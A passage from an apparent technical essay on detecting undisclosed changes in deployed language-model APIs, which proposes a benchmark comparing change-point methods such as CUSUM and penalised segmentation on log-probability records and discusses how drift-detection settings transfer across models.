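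That is a wide range, and autocorrelation may explain some of the changes. Kopteva's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.57 between successive samples, which makes the long-run variance 3.7 times the ordinary variance. Correcting for this would mean raising the penalty by the same factor, but the highest penalty was only 1.7 times the chosen one. The correction is rough because her cost function isn't squared error, and real shifts could have raised the estimated correlation. Kopteva treats the dates as candidates that need support from other measurements. Even if all are real, they describe a changing population of agents, not one deployed model.

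The missing study would run the competing methods on the same logs. The log-probability records are a good place to start, because Chauvin and colleagues have published the code for their experiments. A useful comparison would have four steps:

1. Insert replies from altered models, such as those in TinyChange, into otherwise stable records at known times. Some changes should last, some should end within hours and some should recur.
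2. Set a sliding-window test, CUSUM, FOCuS, live penalised segmentation and a jump model to the same average run length on unchanged data.
3. Measure the detection delay, the missed changes, the error in the dates and the number of alarms per change.
4. Repeat the test on endpoints that nobody used to tune the detectors, and on a score that users care about.

The fourth step matters because settings may not transfer between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed rules for detecting drift within conversations on GPT-4o-mini, then applied them unchanged to two other models. CUSUM detected the drift in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule detected it in 11 and 16 conversations respectively, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 without drift.

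There is some reason to expect penalised segmentation to find more changes than the published window rule did. For one token's log probability with independent noise, four months of hourly data contain about 2,900 observations, so the standard penalty is 15.9. With 24 hours of data on each side of a change, a shift must be 1.15 standard deviations to outweigh that penalty. With three weeks on each side, 0.25 standard deviations is enough. The extra detections might be useful early signs of quantisation, or they might be hardware changes that affect nobody.

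Inserted changes can't settle that question, because the answer depends on the changes providers actually make to their services. So far, providers have confirmed two changes detected by probe-based monitoring, at Together AI and Parasail. Anthropic has published exact dates for several faults, but the log-probability records don't include its models. A convincing comparison would require dated lists of changes from providers, including changes they considered too minor to announce.
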